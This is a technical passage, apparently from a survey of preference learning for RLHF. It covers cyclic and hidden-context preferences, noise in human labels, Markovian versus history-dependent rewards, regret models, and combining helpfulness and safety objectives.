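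The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), uses only the last term. Suppose everyone prefers a fourth answer, Q, to the other three. In two dimensions, the sines of the angles from Q to three evenly spaced directions always add up to zero, so Q can't beat all three. With more dimensions it can, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle such that no answer can beat all its members. Adding r solves the problem because Q can then have a higher score than the others.

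Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, a test that mostly involves picking the best of four answers. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of each model's best version.

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Combined model | 57.6 | 71.0 |

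These gains are small, and on mathematics the best combined Llama model scored 4.4 points below Bradley-Terry. Minor design choices had effects of similar size. For example, removing the limit on the length of v raised accuracy by 0.6 points in a Llama version with more dimensions. The cyclic term also doesn't isolate cycles. If it contained no ranking, the average of v should be zero, but in one trained model it was about (0.13, −0.51).

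The differences were larger after Huang and colleagues used the small Gemma models to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with answers judged by a GPT model, the combined method won 46.8% of comparisons against a fixed baseline, compared with 40.9% for training with Bradley-Terry preferences and 42.1% with the General Preference Model. The combined method also used a different training schedule, which starts with the ranking alone and phases in the cycles. The schedule accounted for 1.75 points of the method's 44.75% win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

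None of these results shows that people have cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues tested the models directly on cycles, but they built those cycles from ratings on separate criteria, as the developers of the General Preference Model had done.

### When the reward model can't see who is judging

Disagreement affects the scores even when the votes contain no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating another option.

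Suppose 60% of judges put helpfulness first and rank the earlier painkiller answers E, A, D, while the other 40% put safety first and rank them D, E, A.

| Answer | Wins against E | Wins against A | Wins against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| D | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |
| A | 0% | – | 60% | 30% |

Most judges prefer A to D, but D gets the higher score because A loses every comparison with E. D's fitted score is 0.30 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of judges prefer D to A, when only 40% do. If the developer removed E from the data, A would score higher than D, even though the judges' preferences between A and D had not changed.

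Borda counts can also differ from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grants lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%, average utility rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Bradley-Terry scores do recover it if the hidden differences between judges act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

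Borda counts also give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. A judge who wants D to win can rank D's closest rival last, even if they think it is a good answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of hidden context using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels record the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, a model trained on the harmlessness labels for 4%, and a model trained on both for 25%. They then trained a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, which should be wider where the labels conflict. Penalising wide distributions reduced the share of prompts for which this model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%. Its accuracy at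 predicting helpfulness labels stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both.

### Why pairwise labels don't reveal the groups

A developer who suspects that the judges fall into groups might try to infer them from the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the mix of judge types. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

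Suppose half the judges rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Votes on every pair then split 50–50. They would split the same way if all six possible rankings were equally common, or if every judge were indifferent and picked at random. Full rankings would distinguish the first two populations, because Y would never come first among the divided judges but would come first a third of the time if all six rankings were equally common.

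InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of information, but the reward model's loss broke them into pairs. Recording which judge made each comparison would also help, if the same judge compared all the pairs in a set.

Strong assumptions can make up for some of the missing information. Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings to pairwise choices. They reliably recovered up to four rankings from artificial data, but they had generated that data from the same kind of mixture.

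### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several judgements per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to infer their preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one person who significantly preferred it.

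Published datasets can understate this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had to restore pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also removed outlying labels and pairs with high disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that judges disagreed on and attributed most of the disagreement to differences in taste or to unclear prompts. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have more than one cause. These findings show what the answers differed on, but not whether each judge would make the same choice again.

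*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared chatbot answers that used their personal information with answers that didn't. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

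If all pairs were equally noisy, 68% consistency would mean that people depart from their own usual choice about one time in five. Two people with identical tastes and this error rate would also agree 68% of the time. Agreement between different people is similar in other datasets. It was 73% for InstructGPT, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench. Noise could therefore explain most of the disagreement in these figures.

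This is only a rough estimate, because the repeat test was small, the task was unusual, and a change to "about the same" counted as inconsistency. Noise and taste can also overlap, since someone with no firm view about length may choose the short answer one day and the long one the next. Researchers would need repeated judgements from several people on the same pairs to separate noise from taste.

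Reward models often fail to reflect disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a split vote appears unanimous in the training data. Training on every individual label made the models less confident overall, but they still didn't distinguish pairs that divided people from pairs they agreed on.

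### Looking for cycles in real judgements

Researchers can find a cycle in one person's preferences only if that person compares all three pairs among three answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this as a cheaper check of consistency than repeating questions. Few datasets include all three comparisons from the same person, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

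A few cycles do not show that someone's preferences are truly cyclic, because noise creates cycles too. Suppose a judge ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst but makes the wrong choice on any pair 20% of the time. The judge's choices form a cycle if only the comparison of X with Z is wrong, or if only that one is right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the judge rarely gets X and Z the wrong way round, and the probability falls to about 8%. A judge who always guesses produces a cycle 25% of the time.

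Feng and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement in people. In their study, 20 graduate students compared six answers to each of 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, one in each order, which gave 30 judgements per question. The two students gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when all six came from the same model.

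They also counted how many of the 30 judgements they would have to change to get a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 for the easier sets and 6.5 for the harder ones. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change even without cycles, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.2 and for 5.0 of the 6.5. Cycles can explain at most part of the rest, and because the study pooled different students, these counts don't show that any one student had cyclic preferences.

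Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models that act as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. Noise alone could produce rates like these. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) supports that explanation, since it found that models that contradict themselves less when asked again also produce fewer cycles.

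Chawla and colleagues found a pattern that independent noise around one ranking can't explain. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Suppose a model has one ranking, and its errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Then if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The models broke this rule too often in nearly every test, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

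A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 on three of the four tasks to almost five for a DeepSeek model on the car dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas and found the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. Those answers came from many people, so the result suggests differences between them and doesn't require anyone to have cyclic preferences.

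How often such differences produce a majority cycle depends on how people's rankings vary. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings of three answers produce one. If each judge's ranking is completely random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real judges agree much more than random rankings would. For example, nearly everyone prefers a correct dose to a dangerous one. A cycle among poor answers also doesn't affect the Nash policy if a better answer beats them all.

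## Rewards for single steps and preferences over whole trajectories

Even if a judge's preferences contain no cycles and no incomparable pairs, rewards for single steps may be unable to express them. The liquid medicine example, where both sentences had to use the same unit, was such a case. It can be simplified to a task with two steps and two actions, a and b, where the matching trajectories aa and bb have a utility of 1 and the mixed trajectories ab and ba have a utility of 0. No sum of step rewards ranks both matching trajectories above both mixed ones.

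A developer might settle for the sum of step rewards that best approximates the utilities. The trajectories that begin with a have utilities of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for the trajectories that begin with b, for those that end with a and for those that end with b. Neither the first action nor the second predicts the utility on its own, so the sum with the smallest squared error gives every trajectory 0.5. Training a system on that reward gives it no incentive to choose aa over ab.

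As with the units, the problem disappears if the state at the second step records the first action. Researchers call this state augmentation, and it can require little memory. Suppose the task has ten steps and the judge wants an even number of b's. The best fit using a sum of step rewards is again 0.5 for all 1,024 trajectories, but adding one bit to the state to record whether the count so far is odd or even solves the problem.

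The reward may need this memory even when the policy doesn't. In the two-step task, a policy that always chooses action *a* gets the full utility without remembering anything. The policy needs to remember the first action only if it doesn't control that action, for example because the user has already written the dose in millilitres.

### Which tasks step rewards can express

The tasks that Abel and colleagues proved inexpressible come in three kinds: sets of acceptable policies, partial rankings of policies, and partial rankings of trajectories. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must give all of them the same value and every other policy a lower one.

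Their main example reverses the matching task. There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal. The same problem arises for a walker on a grid who must keep going in any one direction, if the state records only the walker's position.

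Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. Suppose three of the four policies are acceptable, and the unacceptable one takes the second action in both states. Any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal value gives the fourth the same value. If their values may differ, the developer can express the task by rewarding the first action in both states.

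A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for all state-action pairs, each weighted by the expected number of times the policy visits that pair, discounted where necessary. The requirements are therefore linear inequalities in the rewards, which lets Abel and colleagues find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these results are little evidence of how often people want behavior that rewards cannot express.

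In a process with one state, a Markovian reward can express any set of acceptable policies. A policy there is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works. One example is a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt. Abel and Ho's summary of this work, which states that every finite process has a set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward expresses, is therefore false and stronger than the original theorem.

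### The fifth axiom

A reward that can see the whole history needs only the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For a reward that sees only the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B, multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In terms of utility,

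u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where t·A means step t followed by A. An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rearrange the equation until each side is a lottery:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

The symbol ∼ means "equally good". When γ(t) is 1, each side gives an equal chance of futures A and B, with step t coming before A on the left and before B on the right. The axiom then requires the person to be indifferent to which future is delayed.

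Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a step reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h, with the empty history worth zero. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the usual discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The preferences themselves determine the discount. They also determine the rewards up to a positive scale, so a developer can double every reward but can't add a constant to them.

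The matching task violates the fifth axiom. Under this axiom, if aa is preferred to ab, then playing a on its own must be better than playing b on its own, but the task also prefers bb to ba, which implies the opposite. More generally, the axiom rules out any preference in which an earlier step reverses the ranking of what comes after it. Adding two objectives with different discount rates can also violate it, even if each objective satisfies it alone.

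An agent may also need memory when the designer wants to limit risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the chance result always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance, the second plan scores higher, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the chance result. Once the state includes that result, a step reward can make the plan optimal.

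### Goals without any reward function

If the preferences violate one of the first four axioms, no reward can express them, even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) showed in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that an optimal policy can still exist for such preferences.

Their theorem covers tasks of limited length and requires a total ranking of lotteries that satisfies consistency. This condition means that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Independence is stronger because it also requires that mixing never turn a strict preference into a tie. Under consistency, some deterministic policy is best from every history that can occur. In principle, a developer could find it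 by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action after each history.

One of their examples is a goal that gives safety absolute priority and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Another treats some event as unacceptable, ranks policies that might cause it only by how likely they are to do so, and ranks the rest by average utility. Under this second goal, two answers of different quality become equally good if each carries the same chance of the event, which violates independence but not consistency.

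A total ranking without consistency may have no optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a goal under which an agent at the start should plan to avoid a certain action, but should take it once a particular history has occurred, so no policy is best from both points. The preferences of the developer who maximised helpfulness subject to a minimum average safety rating also violate consistency, because mixing some unsafe answers B with the safe answer D improved the policy. The best policy in that case was random, whereas the optimal policy guaranteed by the theorem is deterministic.

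### Finding the nearest step reward

If no step reward matches the judge's utility, a developer may want to know how much the best approximation loses. Drago and colleagues make a table B with one row for every trajectory and one column for every combination of stage, state and action. An entry is 1 if the trajectory contains that combination and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying B by a list of step rewards r gives the return of every trajectory. They then choose utilities u and rewards r together to minimise

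‖u − Br‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between utilities and returns. The utilities must follow the judge's ranking, with 1 for the best trajectory, 0 for the worst and a gap of at least ε between neighbours. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Its minimum, η, is zero if step rewards can represent the ranking with gaps of that size. When the judge's ranking requires m utilities, the program fits them all and adds up their errors.

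A policy that is optimal for the fitted reward has an average utility at most 2√η below the best policy's, where η is the total squared error between the trajectories' returns and utilities. Each squared error is at most η, so each trajectory's return is within √η of its utility, and any policy's average return is within √η of its average utility. Replacing utilities with returns can therefore understate the best policy's average and overstate the trained policy's, each by up to √η. With m utilities, the bound is 2√(mη).

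In the matching task, the utilities have to be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the best-fitting returns are all 0.5. The four squared errors are 0.25 each, so η is 1 and the bound is 2. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and the bound gives no information. The bound gets looser as tasks get longer. For the ten-step task, η is 256 and the bound is 32, although utility still runs from 0 to 1.

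The bound is loose because it adds up the errors of all the trajectories, while a policy's average can't be wrong by more than the largest single error. Using that error, 0.5, in place of √η gives a bound of 1 for both tasks. A developer can lose that much, since every policy, including one that always plays ab, is optimal for a reward of 0.5 everywhere.

Drago and colleagues' measure of loss compares each policy that is optimal for the true utility with the closest policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. The loss would be zero here because every policy is optimal for the fitted reward, so a perfect match always exists. However, training is not guaranteed to find that match.

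Their formula for the rewards also needs a correction. It is r = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀu, and the inverse exists only if no column of B can be written in terms of the others. A footnote states that this holds when the table includes every possible trajectory. For the matching task the full table is:

| Trajectory | a first | b first | a second | b second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
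| ba | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the last two. Any column can therefore be computed from the other three, so the inverse doesn't exist. This is true of every task with two or more steps, because each trajectory contains exactly one entry for each step. Using a pseudo-inverse instead still gives the best-fitting returns. Many sets of rewards produce those returns, because adding 1 to both first-step rewards and subtracting 1 from both second-step rewards changes no return, and the pseudo-inverse gives one of these sets.

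When the utilities and rewards are chosen together, η can be small because the chosen utilities are easy to fit. Suppose the judge slightly prefers aa to bb, and ab to ba, so the ranking is aa, bb, ab, ba. If ε is 0.1, utilities of 1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0 reduce η from 1 to 0.30. These utilities make the gap between bb and ab as small as the program allows, even though that gap separates the matching pairs from the mixed ones. The ranking alone doesn't rule this out. The bound then limits the loss in the chosen utilities, not in the judge's own.

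### Why finished answers avoid the problem

Language models already have the required memory, because the state is the prompt and all the text so far, and each new token extends it. Different answers therefore end in different states, so a reward function can express any utility over answers by giving zero for every token except the last and scoring the finished answer there. Augmenting the state with this history adds no computation, because the network already reads the whole text.

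The argument covers each answer separately. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to use the same unit in all its conversations but doesn't care which. Always using milligrams and always using millilitres are equally good, and both are better than a mixture. An average of rewards over conversations can't express this, because it makes any mixture of two equally good policies just as good as either. The developer's preference violates independence, so more memory within each conversation wouldn't help.

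A whole conversation can be treated the same way as an answer. Colaço Carr and colleagues model the user's messages as observations and the language model's messages as actions, and let the user's next message depend on everything said before. A score for the complete conversation can express any utility over conversations. However, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues noted in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn interactions in training.

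Agents, which take many actions to complete a task, can also receive one score for a whole attempt, as in GLM-5's training on agent tasks. A single final score can represent the judge's utility, but it doesn't show which of a hundred actions led to it. This gives developers a reason, independent of the judge's preferences, to reward steps separately.

### Where the problem returns

Process rewards score the intermediate steps of a solution. Whether they can express the judge's preferences depends on what the scorer sees and how it assigns scores. If it sees everything up to the current step, and each score is the change in the value of the work so far, the scores add up to the right total. A scorer that sees only the current step can't detect that step five contradicts step two. Even a scorer that sees all the earlier steps can produce the wrong total if it gives one point for each correct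 step. A correct twelve-step proof then earns 12 points and a correct three-step proof earns 3, although the judge may prefer the shorter one.

A scorer that reads only the end of an agent's transcript has the same limitation. Suppose some users tell the agent at the start not to spend money and others allow it. If the scorer doesn't read that instruction, it must give a purchase the same score in both cases. The best fit is an average of the correct scores for the two cases, just as 0.5 was the best fit in the matching task.

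Cutting off the history can also make a policy worse. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy with limited memory can be optimal only if, whenever it can't distinguish between several histories, one action is best in all of them. An agent fails this condition if its memory no longer includes whether it may spend money, because the best action can depend on that permission.

In robotics, the state is often a snapshot of positions and speeds, which leaves out most of what happened earlier. The clip scores that Christiano and colleagues fitted could therefore reflect earlier events only as far as the snapshots recorded them. Snapshots are enough for many movements, but they don't show how many times a robot has already turned over.

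### Learning the missing memory

A developer may not know in advance what information about the past the state should include. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model to learn this. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the model updates its memory and predicts a reward, and it is trained so that the rewards add up to the label for the whole trajectory. The agent then receives the memory as part of its state, which makes the rewards Markovian.

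One of their five tasks rewards the agent for reaching a treasure only if it has already collected a key. The state records only the agent's position. On this task, the average squared error in predicting a trajectory's total reward was 7.8 for a model without memory and 0.4 for their preferred model, which had a memory of two numbers. Agents that didn't receive the memory performed badly even with the correct rewards. In two other tasks, agents with the learned memory and rewards did better than agents with the true ones, possibly because the learned versions were easier to train on.

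This is evidence that the method can recover hidden memory, but not that people's judgements depend on such memory. The labels were numerical totals from formulas that Early and colleagues wrote to require memory, and no person compared or rated anything.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human comparisons, although the researchers supplied them themselves. Their reward at each step depends on everything earlier in the clip. Each step also has a weight, which depends on the complete clip, so the model can treat a few decisive moments as more important than the rest. The clip's value is the weighted sum

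w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_H·r_H

and the difference between two such values enters the Bradley-Terry formula. If every weight is 1 and each reward ignores the past, this is the model that Christiano and colleagues used.

Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, then used each to train agents. The table gives the agents' average scores, with the benchmark's own reward for reference.

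| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone doesn't explain these results. The LSTM model also has memory, yet it was only slightly better than the Markovian model in the maze and worse with the robot arm. The Preference Transformer also performed well when a program labelled the clips by adding up Markovian rewards, which doesn't require memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's use of history produces rewards that are easier to learn from. Much of the gain could therefore come from easier training, even if the preferences were Markovian.

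The clearest case of a need for memory in the Preference Transformer experiments is a double backflip, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed. With 300 comparisons, an agent trained with the Preference Transformer learned the movement, but an agent trained with a Markovian reward didn't.

In the maze, the human labels often differed from the program's. People noticed which way the robot was heading, while the program counted only the reward inside the clip. People may have been judging what would happen after the clip ended, even though their labels could look like a preference that depends on history.

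### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and loses a point for every step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on reward sums predicts that people will choose each equally often. Most people would presumably choose the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

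When each action has a certain result, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from that point on. Here V*(start) is −5. After two steps towards the goal V*(end) is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, and the regret is 4. Putting the difference into the logistic function predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

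In a grid-world experiment, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than reward sums did, and that rewards fitted under the regret model led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on reward sums can fail to, for instance when trajectories can have different lengths. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the robot's best policy is never to reach the goal.

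These findings are compatible with Markovian preferences, because regret can also be written as a sum over steps. Each step contributes V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This difference is the negative of the action's optimal advantage, and it depends only on the current state and action. People who judge by regret are therefore still adding up numbers for single steps, but the numbers are negative advantages instead of rewards.

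*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's preferences reflect the advantage of each step, but a developer fits them as if they reflected reward. The developer then uses the learned advantage as the reward. If the fit is exact, this doesn't change the best policy, because the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. But the advantage depends on the environment as well as the goal. If someone adds a wall to a grid world, a step that used to be a mistake may become the best move, but its learned reward would still be negative.

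The choice between the two models also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high reward, but may still have made a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision, depending on their training and the form they fill in.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by trying to change how people judge. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then asked them to compare clips of it. Showing each clip's total reward made people's choices follow reward sums more closely, and showing its regret made them follow regret more closely, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked, with ten people in each group. When the trained participants moved to a different game, only the training in reward sums still had a significant effect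 on their choices.

Changing the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards reward sums. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect in that experiment. In the second game, regret matched the choices of people without special training more closely than reward sums matched the choices of people trained in them. A developer who assumes that people choose by reward sums would therefore need to change how people label, or fit the regret model instead.

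The two models give the same predictions for the standard chatbot comparison. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V*(start) is the same, and both are finished, so V*(end) is zero. Adding a token has only one possible result, a longer text. The difference in regret is therefore the difference in total reward. The predictions can differ for two opening turns of a conversation, because V*(end) may not be the same for both.

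## Which combinations of objectives one reward can express

A developer who scores answers separately for helpfulness and safety needs a rule for deciding which of two policies is better overall. The usual rule is a weighted sum, such as 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × safety. The developer could also rank policies by the lower of their two scores, or choose the most helpful policy that meets a minimum safety standard. Whether a single reward can express such a rule depends largely on whether the developer applies the rule to each answer or to averages over many answers.

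### Harsanyi's theorem and its counterpart for step rewards

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied how to combine several people's preferences into one preference for the group. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

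U = c + w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + w_k·U_k

Under Pareto indifference, the group's value for a lottery depends only on each person's average utility. Suppose one lottery gives two people averages of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. An even chance of the two lotteries gives each person an average of 0.5, and the axioms require the group to value it halfway between the two. The group's value for any other mixture must likewise be the weighted average of its values for the lotteries in it, so the group's value must change at a constant rate as each person's average rises.

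The "people" can also be objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. A developer who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions has to use a weighted sum of the objectives, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can be negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, accepts negative weights because they let a group oppose a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. Requiring the group to prefer whatever benefits someone and harms nobody makes all the weights positive. Pitis also notes that the theorem fails if people disagree about the probabilities of outcomes.

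*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for step rewards. It considers rules that rank policies by their average returns on each of k step rewards with the same discount. If a single Markovian reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, some weighted sum of the k rewards does too. This doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem, which covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, but policies in a given environment can produce only some lotteries, and the number of possible trajectories may be infinite.

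The theorem requires that a rule's ranking of policies depend only on the k averages, a condition that Skalse and Abate's formal definition of a rule leaves out. Without it, a rule could ignore the objectives and rank policies by an unrelated reward.

### Rules that no weighted sum can reproduce

Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules and find that none can be reduced to a single per-step reward, except in special cases where the rule is nearly trivial.

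| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one step reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, using the next ones only to break ties | The objectives all give the same ranking, the reverse ranking or no ranking |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the averages | The same objective is lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds | By how many averages reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
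| Constraint | By the first objective up to a threshold, then by the second | Every policy reaches the threshold, none exceeds it, or both objectives give the same ranking |

One reward can also express the max-min rule when the objectives all rank policies the same way, an exception they don't list. The minimum then gives the same ranking, so any one of the objectives can serve as the reward.

Three policies for answering the painkiller question show why such rules fail. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. One policy always gives full details without warnings and averages 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Another always refuses and averages 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A third always gives a short, cautious answer and averages 0.45 on both.

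With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the three policies score w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so the third policy never scores highest, whatever the weights.

The developer can also toss a coin for each user and use the first policy on heads and the second on tails. Each objective then averages 0.5, which beats the third policy on both. The max-min rule ranks the coin toss highest, with a score of 0.5, and gives the first two policies 0. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because a mixture's average reward can't exceed the higher of its two policies' average rewards.

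A threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer wants average safety to reach 0.4 and doesn't care how far above 0.4 it goes. Refusing 39% of users isn't enough, refusing 40% is, and refusing more brings no benefit. An average reward changes at a constant rate as the share of refusals grows, so it can't jump at 40% and stay flat everywhere else.

Skalse and Abate explain the failure of the max-min rule differently. They describe an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two objectives to score a point on, and argue that its best choice may depend on the points it already has. That is true if the developer wants balanced totals in every trajectory. But their theorem concerns averages across trajectories, which an agent can balance without memory by tossing a coin at each step.

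Their theorem also requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If a developer only wants to make one particular policy optimal, a step reward that does so always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model slightly widens the range of objectives that training can express. Subramani and colleagues show that penalties on a policy's own probabilities can produce rankings that no reward produces alone. Suppose the reference model gives full details half the time and refuses half the time, and the reward model scores both answers equally. Keeping this even mix incurs no penalty, while always giving details or always refusing incurs a penalty of 0.69β, so the even mix is the single best policy. However, the penalty favours whatever mix the reference model already produces, whether or not it is balanced.

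### Each answer or the average answer

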